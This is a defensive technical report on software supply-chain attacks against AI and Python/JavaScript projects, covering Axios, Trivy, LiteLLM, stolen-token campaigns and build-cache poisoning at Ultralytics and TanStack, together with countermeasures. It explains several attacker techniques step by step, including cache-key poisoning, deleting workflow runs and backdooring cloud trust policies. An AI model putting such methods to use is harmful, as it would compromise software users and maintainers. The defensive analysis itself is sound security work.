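A week after the LiteLLM attack, malicious code reached a pipeline at OpenAI through Axios, a widely used JavaScript library for sending web requests. On 31 March 2026 attackers took over the Axios maintainer's npm account and published two versions, 1.14.1 and 0.30.4, that installed a backdoor on Windows, macOS and Linux. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Google attributes the attack to a North Korean group it calls UNC1069, so TeamPCP was probably not responsible.

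OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) says that a GitHub Actions workflow downloaded and ran version 1.14.1 of Axios that day. The workflow helped sign OpenAI's macOS applications, including ChatGPT Desktop and Codex, and had access to the certificate that Macs use to verify that an application comes from OpenAI. Someone who stole that certificate could sign their own program to make it look like OpenAI's.

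OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not taken the certificate, partly because of when the malicious code ran and when the certificate became available in the job. It found no sign that anyone had accessed user data or altered its software. It still treated the certificate as stolen, replaced it, and told Mac users to update their applications before it revoked the old one on 8 May. OpenAI reached these conclusions with help from a forensics firm it hired.

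The company named two mistakes as the root cause. The workflow referred to an action by a movable tag instead of a commit hash, and it set no minimum age for new packages. The missing minimum age probably mattered more, because the attackers had published a new version of Axios and had not moved a tag. A commit hash would have helped only if the pinned action also fixed the version of Axios.

### Pinning by commit hash

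If Fernhill's workflow specifies the scanner by commit hash, moving the tag does not change which code the workflow runs. Aqua calls pinning to a commit hash the only reliable protection against moved tags, and projects that had pinned trivy-action to a recent safe commit were not affected by the attack of 19 March.

Pinning trivy-action to a commit hash did not protect some projects with older pins. Until 9 April 2025, trivy-action called setup-trivy by tag, so a project that had pinned an earlier commit ran a clean copy of trivy-action, which then downloaded the malicious setup-trivy. Users who pinned the action but told it to install the latest version of the scanner had a similar problem, because for about three hours the latest version was the malicious 0.69.4. A hash fixes a tool's own code but doesn't cover anything that code downloads when it runs. Fernhill therefore needs to check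 what a tool downloads before relying on a pin.

A hash can also point to an attacker's code. To build the malicious Trivy release, the attacker changed a line in the release workflow to reference GitHub's checkout action by the hash of an "imposter commit", which appeared to belong to that action but was not written by GitHub. Its code downloaded malicious source files during the build. These files never appeared in Trivy's main branch, and people who built Trivy from its source code got a clean program. Anyone who approves a pin should therefore confirm that the hash belongs to a version the tool's makers released.

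Another GitHub feature, immutable releases, is meant to stop anyone from moving a tag after publication. The maintainers credit it with saving tag 0.35.0. Aqua's post also cites Socket's alternative explanation, that this tag already pointed to the code the attacker was copying and that replacing it might have drawn attention. The feature later hindered the recovery because GitHub treated the attacker's moved tags as immutable releases and displayed an "Immutable" badge beside them. The maintainers could not reuse the old names and had to publish the restored versions under new ones.

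Some organisations decide centrally which tools their projects may use. According to the Apache Software Foundation's *Trivy Security Incident*, the foundation had allowed some third-party actions because GitHub had verified their creators, but it disabled all of these after the Trivy attack. Projects then had to request approval for the versions they needed, and the foundation warned that some builds would fail in the meantime.

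### Lock files

A lock file pins packages the way a commit hash pins actions. It lists every package that a project installs, including indirect dependencies, with an exact version and a hash of each file. PyPI warns that listing versions alone is not enough, because without hashes the installer can't detect whether a file has changed.

The LiteLLM attack gives some evidence that pinning dependency versions works. The project's official Docker image pinned every dependency and never included the malicious releases. Many of the people at risk had not chosen LiteLLM themselves. Another tool, such as a framework for building AI agents, had installed it without pinning a version. A lock file that included indirect dependencies would have protected them too.

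A lock file protects only the packages that are installed from it. LiteLLM's pipeline installed the Trivy scanner with a separate command, through a Linux package system, so a lock file for the project's Python packages would not have covered it. And if a developer had updated the lock file at noon on 24 March, it would have recorded the malicious version as approved.

### A waiting period for new versions

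A simple remedy for that last problem is to ignore any version less than a few days old. PyPI recommends such a waiting period, giving three days as an example, and Python's main installation tools now support one. The table compares recent attacks, using times from the Trivy advisory, PyPI and, for Axios, CPO Magazine.

| What the attacker changed | How long it was available | Would a three-day wait have avoided it? |
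|---|---|---|
| tj-actions tags, March 2025 | Parts of two days | No, existing tags moved |
| trivy-action tags | About 12 hours | No, existing tags moved |
| setup-trivy tags | About 4 hours | No, existing tags moved |
| Trivy 0.69.4 | About 3 hours | Yes |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | About 2.5 hours | Yes |
| telnyx 4.87.1 and 4.87.2 | About 3.7 hours | Yes |
| Axios 1.14.1 and 0.30.4 | About 3 hours | Yes |

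A waiting period for new versions does not protect against moved tags, because moving a tag creates no new version. An installer can check when a package registry received a file and reject anything too recent. But when a workflow names a tag, GitHub fetches whatever the tag points to without checking its age. Checking commit dates would not have caught the forged Trivy commits either, because they carried dates from years earlier. Fernhill therefore needs both hashes for its actions and a waiting period for its packages.

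Waiting can delay fixes for serious flaws, so PyPI advises developers to combine it with a check for known vulnerabilities. A waiting period also relies on someone else to find the malware. In LiteLLM's case, people who had installed the package found it, and 13 users reported it to PyPI. If everyone waited three days, the researchers who scan new uploads would have to find the malware, and an attacker might write code that stays inactive until the wait is over.

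### Keeping scanners away from publishing secrets

These measures all try to keep a malicious tool out, but a project can also limit what the tool can access if it gets in. A scanner has to read code, but it doesn't need a password that publishes packages. Boost Security's *AquaSecurity's Trivy Supply Chain Compromise Incident Response Guide* (2026) recommends splitting a workflow into separate jobs and giving each one only the secrets it needs. At Fernhill, one job would scan the code, and another job on a different machine would hold the PyPI token and upload the package.

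LiteLLM rebuilt its pipeline along these lines after the attack. It planned to run unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing in four isolated environments, and it moved towards trusted publishing, which replaces the stored token with a short-lived one. On 30 March it released version 1.83.0 through the new system. The same separation would have helped OpenAI, where one workflow had access to both the downloaded package and the signing certificate, and the order of the steps may have been the only thing that kept the package from accessing the certificate.

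Separate jobs don't protect a secret stored on a developer's own computer, and Boost Security could not rule out that LiteLLM's credentials leaked from such a computer. Separate jobs also don't stop someone who can act as the people in charge of releases. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* reports that the intruder behind the malicious LiteLLM release of October 2026 used one engineer's GitHub account to start the release and another's to approve it.

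## Stolen tokens for code hosting and package publishing

An attacker with a valid token doesn't need a fault in the pipeline or a tampered build tool. GitHub, PyPI and Hugging Face check that a token is genuine and permits the request, but they can't verify that the sender is its owner. If the attacker uses a Fernhill developer's stolen token to change the training code, GitHub records the change under the developer's name.

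### What each kind of token can change

A GitHub user creates a personal access token so that a script or tool can act for them. The token may cover every repository they can edit, including projects they left years ago. An application token gives an outside service similar access. For example, when a developer connects their GitHub account to the hosting company Fly.io, GitHub issues the company's app a token to act as that developer. Attackers used stolen tokens of this kind in November 2026, according to Cybernews' *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos*.

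| Token | Who normally uses it | What a thief can change | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal access token | A developer's scripts and tools | Code, and often workflows, in every repository it covers | On its expiry date, if it has one, or when someone revokes it |
| Application token | A service connected to GitHub | Whatever the user has allowed the service to change | When it expires or someone revokes it |
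| Per-run token | One job in a workflow | The repository that the job belongs to | When the job ends |
| Registry token | A publishing workflow | Releases of one project, or of all the owner's projects | Usually only when someone revokes it |
| Model hub token | A training or upload script | Weights, datasets and description pages | When it expires or someone revokes it |

Each of these tokens can also have narrower permissions. A read-only token can't alter anything, but a thief can still use it to copy private code and search that code for stronger credentials.

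### Why deleting a leaked token does not disable it

Suppose a Fernhill developer pastes a Hugging Face token into a training script, commits it, and deletes the line an hour later. The token remains in the repository's history and in any copy someone made in the meantime, and it keeps working until someone revokes it by telling Hugging Face to stop accepting it. Developers call replacing a credential "rotation", and a rotation that creates a new token without revoking the old one leaves any stolen copy working.

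Two findings from 2023 showed that leaked credentials could expose models as well as code to tampering. In September, Wiz reported that Microsoft had published in a public GitHub repository a storage link that let anyone write to files, including models. The link itself granted the permission, so a visitor needed no account or password. In December, Lasso Security reported exposed Hugging Face tokens with write access to the repositories of well-known model organisations. Neither firm reported that anyone had altered a model.

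### GhostAction

Attackers have used stolen GitHub credentials to collect more credentials automatically. In September 2025, GitGuardian, a firm that looks for leaked secrets, documented one such campaign, GhostAction. The attackers used the accounts of 327 developers to add a malicious workflow to 817 repositories, and the workflow sent 3,325 secrets to their server. One of the repositories belonged to FastUUID, a package that LiteLLM depends on, but nobody published a malicious version of the package.

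PyPI's security team invalidated the affected registry tokens and found no sign that the attackers had used them on PyPI. The team could easily have been too late, because GitGuardian's warning about the wider campaign arrived on 5 September and sat in a spam folder until the 10th, according to PyPI's *Token Exfiltration Campaign via GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025). Many maintainers had replaced their tokens themselves.

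GhostAction returned in August 2026 and peaked on 8 and 9 October. ENTER.CO's *Hackers robaron accesos de GitHub y apuntaron a claves de OpenAI* gives GitGuardian's totals of about 1,900 hijacked accounts and more than 30,000 repositories. The attackers tried to steal 3,174 secrets, but it is unknown how many they obtained.

The October workflow was disguised as a security audit. It copied the secrets that the repository's real workflows used, then searched the current files and the entire history for keys to cloud services and to AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Searching the history meant it could find keys that a developer had deleted years earlier but never revoked.

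StepSecurity's *Top CI/CD Security Incidents* describes activity on two of the hijacked accounts. On 8 October the attacker used one, belonging to the developer Henry Wu, to add the workflow to 318 repositories, 279 of them forks, in 16 minutes. These included two of Wu's AI projects, pyllama and chatllama, which Poireault (2026) lists as affected in *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos*. The workflow's presence in them doesn't prove that it found anything to steal.

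The attackers also targeted athenadriver, a project that Wu originally wrote and Uber now owns. Wu still had write access, so the attackers could push the workflow directly to the main branch without Uber's usual review. The run's log shows that their server acknowledged the data four seconds after the workflow started.

GitHub began to block the workflow on 9 October, and ENTER.CO reports that the attackers obtained no secrets in further waves on the 10th and 12th. The attackers had also reactivated 92 malicious workflows from 2025, which the owners had never deleted, by pointing them at a new server. By 5 October 2026, owners had cleaned only 124 of the 772 repositories affected in the August and September wave.

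### Gheist and the limits of GitHub's approval hold

A separate campaign, Gheist, ran into the hold on suspicious workflow runs that GitHub had introduced in July. Wiz tracked Gheist from mid-September and recovered more than 13,500 malicious branches from over 850 compromised accounts. The attacker's program created a branch in each repository it could reach and added a workflow that printed the repository's secrets to the workflow's log. GitHub normally hides secrets in logs, but only if they appear exactly as stored, so the workflow encoded them first. The program then downloaded the log and deleted the run.

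The hold stopped every public-repository run that Wiz examined, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gheist Attackers Stumble in Attempt to Abuse GitHub Tokens*. But it doesn't apply to private repositories or to GitHub Enterprise Server, which companies run on their own machines. Help Net Security's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026) reports that Wiz saw the workflows finish in private repositories, where the secrets at risk often belong to production systems. If Fernhill keeps its unreleased training code in a private repository, that repository has less protection from this attack than the public one.

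### wfx-loot

The largest of these campaigns began on 10 November 2026. Aikido, the security firm that spotted it, named it wfx-loot after the attacker's labels for the malware and the stolen data. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* gives Aikido's early count of 4,837 compromised accounts, which had opened pull requests in 61,764 repositories. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* reports that the malware had run and sent out credentials in at least 1,835 of those repositories. Cybernews later reported about 66,500 pull requests and 1,970 confirmed runs. All these figures exclude private repositories, which outsiders can't see.

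Each pull request tested whether the stolen token could write to the repository, and did no harm itself. About one in six went to a repository that the account did not own but could edit as a collaborator or organisation member. When Aikido counted, 92% of the pull requests were still open, so most owners had probably not noticed them.

When the token had enough access, the attacker added a script of about 1,500 lines. They usually put it in an existing workflow, but sometimes they attached it to a package's installation step or created a new workflow on a temporary branch. In one repository of the file-sharing project Nextcloud, they added it to an ordinary script that a workflow already called. GitHub's July hold evidently did not stop the confirmed runs. One possible explanation is that a small edit to a familiar workflow looks less suspicious than a new file.

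As soon as the workflow started, the attacker reversed the change and deleted the run with its logs, all within about a minute. GitHub numbers a workflow's runs in order, so often the only remaining sign was a missing number in the sequence. The attacker didn't always remove everything, though. Cybernews found more than 28,000 commits on GitHub with one of the campaign's standard messages.

The script also tried to give the attacker access that would survive a password change, by editing settings in the victim's cloud accounts. On Amazon's cloud, a role is a set of permissions that approved accounts can use temporarily, and its trust policy lists those accounts. The script rewrote the policy to accept any Amazon account, so the attacker could return from their own account. It also created new long-lived Amazon keys, which stay valid if the owner replaces only the old ones. On Microsoft's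 Azure, it configured applications to accept sign-ins from workflows in the compromised repository, which could still sign in after the owner had replaced every token.

GhostAction's victims were significantly more likely than others to be hit by wfx-loot. In more than 100 repositories, the wfx-loot attacker put the new script inside GhostAction's old workflow files. Aikido still thinks different people ran the two campaigns. GitGuardian says stolen GitHub credentials circulate among several groups, which would explain the overlap.

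### What the thieves took

The wfx-loot script copied source code, pipeline secrets, cloud keys, private encryption keys and command history. TecnoAndroid's *GitHub, 4.837 account violati per rubare segreti e chiavi cloud* lists credentials for Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic among the targets. An attacker could use a Hugging Face token with write access to tamper with weights and datasets, but an OpenAI or Anthropic key gives no access to that company's weights.

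Some altered software did reach package registries. In the wfx-loot campaign, projects' automatic publishing included the script in a PHP package, neuronai-studio, and in two versions of a module for the Go programming language. The Go versions were harmless to users because the script was in a workflow file that Go doesn't run when it builds the module. When Socket published its findings on GhostAction's October wave, it had seen no malicious releases on PyPI or crates.io, the Rust package registry.

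Neither campaign is known to have altered a model or dataset, but investigators mostly examined GitHub repositories and package registries. A thief can also keep a working token for months before using it, so tampering could come later.

### How trusted publishing works

A project can avoid storing a registry token. PyPI's *Introducing 'Trusted Publishers'* (2023) announced a method in which the pipeline proves its identity each time it publishes and receives a token for that release only. According to PyPI (2025), npm, crates.io and RubyGems (the Ruby registry) have since adopted similar methods.

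Fernhill would begin by telling PyPI which GitHub repository and which workflow file may publish its package. It can also name a deployment environment, a GitHub feature that groups secrets with rules about who may use them. Trail of Bits' *Trusted publishing* (2023) and PyPI's *Internals and Technical Details* describe what happens at each release:

1. The workflow builds the package and asks GitHub for an identity token. GitHub signs the token, which contains claims about the run, such as its repository, workflow file and environment.
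2. The workflow sends the identity token to PyPI.
3. PyPI checks GitHub's signature and compares the claims with the details that Fernhill registered. It also checks the permanent ID number of the repository's owner, so nobody can take over an abandoned GitHub username and publish in the old owner's place.
4. If everything matches, PyPI issues an upload token that lasts 15 minutes and works only for projects that trust this workflow.
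5. The workflow uploads the package with that token.

This removes the stored registry token, the kind of credential that GhostAction looked for and that an attacker took from LiteLLM's pipeline in March 2026. A token left in an old log or backup will have expired long ago. Code from a stranger's fork cannot obtain an identity token unless the project runs it through the "pull_request_target" event.

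An attacker can still steal a short-lived token and use it before it expires, as happened in the attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. Because of this risk, PyPI's *Security model and considerations* recommends building and publishing in separate jobs.

A stolen GitHub token is a more serious problem, because anyone who can commit freely to a repository can usually edit its publishing workflow too. Under trusted publishing, PyPI would issue an upload token to the attacker's version of the workflow because the repository and file name still match, and it wouldn't examine the code in the package.

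In October 2026, an attacker did something similar to SubQuery, which makes tools for indexing blockchain data. According to StepSecurity, the attacker created a temporary branch in SubQuery's repository and replaced the publishing workflow there, while the main branch stayed unchanged throughout. They first published a test release to confirm that this method worked. In a second release about half an hour later, the workflow discarded the package it had just built and uploaded a malicious one from the attacker's server.

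PyPI suggests closing this gap with required reviewers. If Fernhill registers an environment called "release" with PyPI and sets GitHub to require a second person's approval before any job can use that environment, a thief with one developer's token can edit the workflow but can't complete a release. This fails if the thief controls two accounts, as the intruder did in LiteLLM's second compromise in October. PyPI also warns that trusted publishers belong to projects, so removing a departing colleague from the project does not remove any publisher they registered.

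### Narrower tokens, expiry and secret scanning

Trusted publishing protects only uploads to the registry, so Fernhill also has to limit what its GitHub and Hugging Face tokens can do. The attacker who reached 318 repositories through Wu's account could have done far less with a token restricted to one repository. StepSecurity suspects that the October attackers used personal access tokens from earlier leaks, but nobody has confirmed it.

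GitHub can also issue tokens that can change code but not workflow files. This restriction would block a campaign that only adds workflows, but it would not have prevented the edit at Nextcloud, because the attacker changed a script that the workflow called, much as the researchers had done at PyTorch in 2023.

Token expiry dates would have helped against Gheist. Wiz traced some of the tokens it used to malware on developers' computers and others to earlier supply chain attacks, including the Trivy attack in March. A token stolen that month with a 90-day lifetime would have expired by September, when Wiz began tracking the campaign. But expiry dates do little against wfx-loot's method, which takes about a minute.

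Secret scanning finds tokens that their owners publish by accident. PyPI begins every upload token with the same few characters, so GitHub can search public repositories for them and report any it finds to PyPI, which revokes them automatically. Identity tokens have no such marker, which is one reason PyPI exchanges them for tokens of its own. If a Fernhill developer committed a PyPI token to a public repository, scanning would probably catch it, perhaps before anyone used it. But scanning can't detect a token that malware sends straight to a thief's server, and it works only for services that give their tokens a recognisable format and act on the reports.

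### Branch protection and who can override it

Branch protection rules control how a branch, usually the main one, can change. They can require a pull request, another person's approval and passing automated tests, which GitHub records as status checks. The GhostAction attackers pushed their workflows without a pull request, even at Uber, where a rule requiring one from everyone would have blocked the push.

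On GitHub, a repository's administrators can bypass branch protection unless the project has extended it to them. Owners may keep this exception for emergencies, but it makes administrators' tokens the most useful to an attacker. An attacker with an administrator's full rights can also switch the protection off, make a change and switch it on again.

The wfx-loot script forged status checks so that GitHub recorded tests as passed when they had not. Requiring a person's approval as well as a passing test defeats this. But a rule on the main branch doesn't apply to other branches, and both the SubQuery attacker and Gheist worked from new ones. Fernhill therefore needs to protect the secrets too, by putting them in an environment that accepts only the main branch or requires approval. GitHub says that when approval is required, a job can't read the environment's secrets until a reviewer approves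 the job.

### The order of recovery

In an attack in October 2026, immediately revoking the stolen token would have destroyed the victim's files. The attacker had put malware into the npm package of Tensorlake, a software company. On a developer's computer, the malware checked every minute for up to 24 hours whether GitHub still accepted the token, and deleted the user's home folder if it did not. StepSecurity advises removing this monitoring program before revoking the token. The delay gives the attacker a few more minutes to use the token, so this order makes sense only for computers that may have run such malware.

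Next, the project has to find and revoke the credential that let the attacker in, whether that is a developer's token, a connected app or a login session. If it replaces its other secrets first, the attacker can read the new ones, which may have happened at Aqua Security between the two attacks on Trivy. The project also has to delete the attacker's workflows and scripts from every branch before it stores new secrets.

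The project can then replace every secret that the affected workflows could reach, including old ones in the repository's history. It can't rule out any secrets by checking which runs are still visible, since attackers delete runs. Cloud providers keep their own sign-in records, and Help Net Security notes that a project without GitHub logs can still use these to prove a workflow ran on an attacker's branch. After wfx-loot, the owner also has to check every connected cloud account for altered trust policies, unfamiliar sign-in rules and new keys.

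None of this restores a file that the intruder changed while the token worked. Fernhill would still need to compare its package releases, weights and datasets with copies it made before the theft, and check its Hugging Face commit history for uploads that no one on staff remembers making.

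## Build caches that carry an attacker's files into an official release

An attacker can get malicious code into an official release without a publishing token by placing a file where the project's release workflow will pick it up, such as the build cache. The workflow then builds and publishes the altered package itself.

GitHub's own runners start clean, so without a cache, Fernhill's pipeline would have to download the same libraries and tools for every run. GitHub stores the saved downloads under a key. The key often includes a hash of the project's lock file, so a workflow reuses the files only while the dependencies stay the same.

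Cache poisoning means saving an attacker's files under a key that a more privileged run will later request. That run then uses them as if the project had downloaded them itself.

### How a later run finds the saved files

*Hunting for GitHub Actions bugs with zizmor* (Woodruff, 2025) explains that a run looks for a matching key first among the files saved on its own branch, then among those saved on the default branch. Runs on any branch can therefore use files saved on the default branch, but runs on the default branch can't use files saved on other branches. An ordinary pull request from a fork saves its files in a separate area that a release run on the default branch doesn't search.

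Until June 2026, workflows triggered by the "pull_request_target" event got around this separation because they saved their files to the main branch's cache. A stranger whose code ran in such a workflow could fill the cache that the release workflow would use.

Giving the workflow a read-only token didn't prevent this, because GitHub uses a different token to save to the cache. Adnan Khan, the researcher who broke into GitHub's image repository, noticed the problem while building a tool to find pwn requests. Some of its results looked like false alarms, since the workflows ran strangers' code but had no secrets and could only read the repository. In *The Monsters in Your Build Cache* (2024), he showed that an attacker could still use them to reach other workflows through the cache. *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024) lists repositories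 where Khan could have taken deployment secrets this way, including several for Google's web framework Angular and one at the security company Chainguard.

GitHub has since made one part of the attack harder and another easier. A copied cache token used to work for six hours, even after the job had ended. Khan noted in January 2025 that attackers could no longer save files after the job ended. Attackers can't overwrite a key that is already in use, but in November 2025 GitHub began deleting old entries as soon as a repository's cache exceeded 10 GB. According to *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular*, an attacker can now fill the cache with junk data to force out the genuine files, then save their own under the same key, all in one run.

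### How a clean repository produces a malicious package

Suppose Fernhill has a workflow that measures how much each pull request would enlarge its package. It starts on "pull_request_target" so that it can post the result as a comment. A stranger sends a pull request with an altered build script. When the workflow runs the script, the script replaces the downloaded tool that bundles Fernhill's code into a package. The workflow then saves the tools folder to the main branch's cache. The stranger has made sure that the cache key matches the one the release workflow will request, which is easy because the workflow and the lock file are public. The stranger then closes the pull request without anyone at Fernhill having merged it.

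A few days later the staff tag a new version. The release workflow downloads Fernhill's clean code, restores the tools from the cache and runs the altered bundling program, which adds a few lines to the code that loads the model. The workflow uploads the result to PyPI with its usual credentials, and the public source stays clean.

A release built from a poisoned cache comes from a genuine workflow run on a genuine commit. Changing the source would have left a commit in the repository's history that someone could find and reverse, and a release uploaded with a stolen PyPI token would have no matching workflow run. Replacing every token doesn't end the attack, because the next release will restore the same files unless someone deletes them from the cache.

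### Ultralytics, December 2024

The Ultralytics computer vision package had about 68 million downloads from PyPI when Woodruff described the attack on it. The attacker got in through a branch name that a workflow inserted into a command. According to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), Khan reported this flaw on 14 August 2024, Ultralytics fixed it the same day, and a new version of the affected action reintroduced it ten days later.

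On 4 December an account called openimbot opened two pull requests, at 19:33 and 19:57 UTC, from branches whose names contained a command. The command downloaded a script that, according to Woodruff, copied the cache token, an access token for the project's bot account and an old PyPI token. The attacker then poisoned the cache of Python packages that the publishing workflow used.

The attacker still needed the publishing workflow to run, which happened only when Glenn Jocher, the company's chief executive, pushed to the repository. Someone using the bot account removed this restriction, and Woodruff presumes it was the attacker. Version 8.3.41 reached PyPI at 20:51, less than an hour after the second pull request.

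The published package differed from the source in two functions. One downloaded a program that mines the cryptocurrency Monero, and the other ran it in the background. Mining keeps a processor busy, so people soon noticed. At 23:46 a user of Google Colab, a service for running Python on Google's machines, reported that Google had blocked their account for mining. At 05:34 the next morning, someone reported on Ultralytics' GitHub page that the PyPI package didn't match the repository. The release was removed at 09:15, after being available for about 12 hours.

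Jocher started the next release, 8.3.42, himself at 12:46 that day. Removing the first package had not cleaned the pipeline that built it, so the new release also contained the miner. It stayed on PyPI for an hour.

About 36 hours later, on 7 December, the attacker uploaded versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 directly to PyPI, bypassing the pipeline. Ultralytics hadn't revoked its old PyPI token when it moved to trusted publishing, or after the first attack. Both versions were available for about eight hours.

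PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* distinguishes the two rounds because the first came through the project's publishing workflow, while the second had no matching activity on GitHub. PyPI's records rule out the claim in *GitHub Actions security in Python packages* that a stored token also published the first two versions. PyPI said it would consider revoking tokens that go unused while a project publishes by the newer method, which might have disabled this token before the attack.

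Woodruff thought Ultralytics was very lucky that the attacker chose such a noisy and relatively harmless payload. A program that copied credentials once and then stopped would not have overloaded users' processors.

### TanStack, 11 May 2026

The attack on TanStack's JavaScript libraries left fewer traces in the repository. TanStack's *Postmortem* (Linsley, 2026), published the same day, describes the sequence of events.

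On 10 May the attacker forked a TanStack repository and renamed the copy so that searches for forks would miss it. They added a malicious script under an invented identity, "claude", which had no connection to Anthropic's model. The next morning they opened a pull request and claimed it simplified a build. TanStack's ordinary tests did not run because they were waiting for a maintainer's approval. But a workflow that measured package size used the "pull_request_target" trigger, which needs no approval, so it ran and built the attacker's code.

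The person who wrote that workflow had seen part of the danger and had put the build in a separate job with read-only permissions, away from the job that posted comments. But the build job could still save files to the cache. At 11:29 UTC it saved 1.1 GB of files, including the attacker's, under the exact key that the release workflow would request. Two minutes later the attacker changed the pull request so that it showed no edits, closed it and deleted the branch.

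Almost eight hours later, at 19:15, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow, and the workflow restored the poisoned files. The malicious code ran during the build and took the temporary identity token for npm from the runner's memory. The tests then failed, so the workflow skipped its own publishing step, but the malware used the token to send packages to npm directly. A second merge started another run, and the same thing happened.

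The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) lists 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, two of each, published between about 19:20 and 19:26. npm accepted them because they were published under TanStack's trusted identity, and they also had valid build records. Nobody had stolen an npm token or edited the publishing workflow.

Outside researchers reported the packages about half an hour after the first ones appeared. Linsley admits that TanStack had no alerts of its own and that the failed tests helped. If the attacker's code had not broken the tests, the normal publishing step would have run and produced less suspicious packages, perhaps for hours. Removal was slow because npm doesn't let maintainers withdraw a package that other packages depend on, so TanStack had to wait for npm's staff to delete nearly all of the attacker's packages.

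When the postmortem appeared, some details were still unconfirmed, and TanStack had yet to check the logs to verify that the package-size workflow had called GitHub's cache action. The timing and the matching key still make the explanation convincing.

### How the attack reached Mistral AI and Guardrails AI

The TanStack malware ran when someone installed an affected package. It collected cloud keys, GitHub tokens and other credentials, then looked for other packages the victim maintained and published infected versions of them. LiteLLM lists 65 packages from the automation company UiPath among the victims of the wider Mini Shai-Hulud campaign. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* reports that the attack reached the company on 11 May. Mandiant, an investigations firm, later found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code Grafana delivers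 to users.

Two Python libraries for AI work were also affected within hours. One was mistralai, which developers use to call the models of the French company Mistral AI. *GitHub Actions security in Python packages* describes the malicious mistralai release as another case of cache poisoning. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) suggests a different route, reporting that the company's investigation found an affected developer device and no impact on its infrastructure.

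GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) adds that Mistral's repository has no tag, commit or release run for version 2.4.6. The upload bypassed the normal pipeline, so a poisoned cache there can't have produced it. The attacker probably used a credential from the infected device, though neither advisory names one. The normal pipeline used trusted publishing, but *GitHub Actions security in Python packages* says that mistralai also had a stored token. If both are right, Mistral may have made the same mistake as Ultralytics and kept an old token it no longer needed.

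Version 2.4.6 was on PyPI for about three hours on 12 May. Whenever code loaded the library on Linux, it downloaded and ran a program that collected credentials. The attacker also published nine versions across three of Mistral's npm packages, but these didn't work because they referred to a missing file.

The other library was guardrails-ai, which checks the output of language models. Gurucul's *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package* reports, citing the project's own advisory, that someone stole an employee's GitHub access token. The thief used it to start workflows in several repositories, obtained deployment secrets from them, and used one to publish version 0.10.1. The release contained about 15 extra lines, which downloaded a program with the same name as the one in Mistral's package. Both incidents also involved a web address that imitated TanStack's name,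 so the same group was probably behind them. NVD's *CVE-2026-45758* dates the upload to about 6 p.m. Pacific time on 11 May.

Of these releases, only TanStack's are known to have come from a poisoned cache. The attack then spread through stolen credentials, so it could also have reached projects that don't use a build cache.

### What each control would have done

The table compares five controls. Ultralytics has two columns because its attacker changed methods between the rounds.

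| Control | Ultralytics 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 | Ultralytics 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 | TanStack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restored cache in the release job | Blocks this route, but the attacker had other credentials | No effect | Stops it |
| Caches separated by trust level | Blocks the first attempt | No effect | Stops it |
| A publishing job that only uploads | Publishes the altered package anyway | No effect | Keeps the npm identity token from the malware |
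| Human approval | Might stop 8.3.41, probably not 8.3.42 | Works only if the registry requires it | Probably works if the approval comes after the build |
| Comparison of package and source | Finds the miner | Finds the miner | Finds the added files |

The simplest control is to build releases without restoring a cache. Fernhill's release workflow would download fresh copies of its tools, with their hashes pinned, and take a few minutes longer. Fernhill could keep the cache for everyday tests, where speed matters more. TanStack went further, switching off all its pnpm (JavaScript package manager) and GitHub Actions caches and no longer using "pull_request_target", according to heise's *After cyberattacks*.

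Many projects still had the weakness at the time of the attack. In the May 2026 count of repositories behind PyPI packages, 15,371 had a privileged job that restored a cache a less privileged job could write to. Of these, 1,348 also had a dangerous trigger, which made the combination used against TanStack possible.

A project can keep the time savings of caching by separating its caches by trust level. Nx's *Can you trust your build cache* advises that a protected branch should never read files that an untrusted branch could have written, and that pipelines for forks should get read-only access at most. Giving the release workflow a different cache key is not enough, because the attacker can read the new key in the workflow file.

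GitHub introduced this kind of separation about six weeks after the TanStack attack, when it made the cache read-only for events triggered by outsiders. That would have stopped the TanStack attacker, who had no other known way into the release workflow. The Ultralytics attacker also had the bot's access token, and could probably have used it to start a workflow that still had permission to save files to the cache.

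GitHub still lets workflows write to the main branch's cache when they start on a push, on a schedule or by hand. If one of these runs uses a compromised tool, the tool can poison the cache without a pull request, as Khan warned in his original research. If Fernhill had run the malicious Trivy scanner every night on its main branch, the scanner could have left files in the cache for the next release, even if the scan job had no publishing secrets. GitHub's change also covers only its own cache. Build tools such as Nx can use a separate one, with its own tokens, and the project has to restrict those tokens itself.

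Separating the build from the upload protects the publishing credential. One job builds the package, and a second job on another machine uploads it to the registry. Only the second job can request an identity token, and it runs no tests, build scripts or files restored from a cache. At TanStack, the malware would have found no identity token for npm in the memory of the machine it ran on, and the failed tests would have stopped the workflow before the second job began.

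But this separation doesn't check what is in the file. At Ultralytics, the miner was already in the package when the build finished, so a separate publishing job would still have uploaded it. Fernhill therefore needs a clean build as well as a separate upload.

Maintainers can approve a release before the publishing job starts or after the package reaches the registry. At TanStack, a maintainer asked to approve the release run in advance would have seen a genuine fix by a known contributor, and would probably have agreed. With npm's staged publishing, which GitHub introduced the same month, maintainers give approval after the upload. TanStack's maintainers would have found 84 packages waiting from two runs marked as failed, which would have been much harder to approve by mistake. Linsley names the lack of a review for each release as a weakness of trusted publishing.

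If GitHub had required approval for each release, someone at Ultralytics might have questioned 8.3.41 because the bot had started that release. Jocher started the release of 8.3.42 himself, so he would presumably have approved it unless he had looked inside the package. The rule would not have affected the last two versions, which never went through GitHub.

Comparing the package with the source is the only one of the five that would have caught all the malicious versions, however the attacker published them. An Ultralytics user did this by hand almost nine hours after the first release. A project can automate the check by building the tagged source on a clean machine without a cache and comparing the result with the package users download from the registry. The check has to use the registry's copy because the malware at TanStack bypassed the project's own publishing step.

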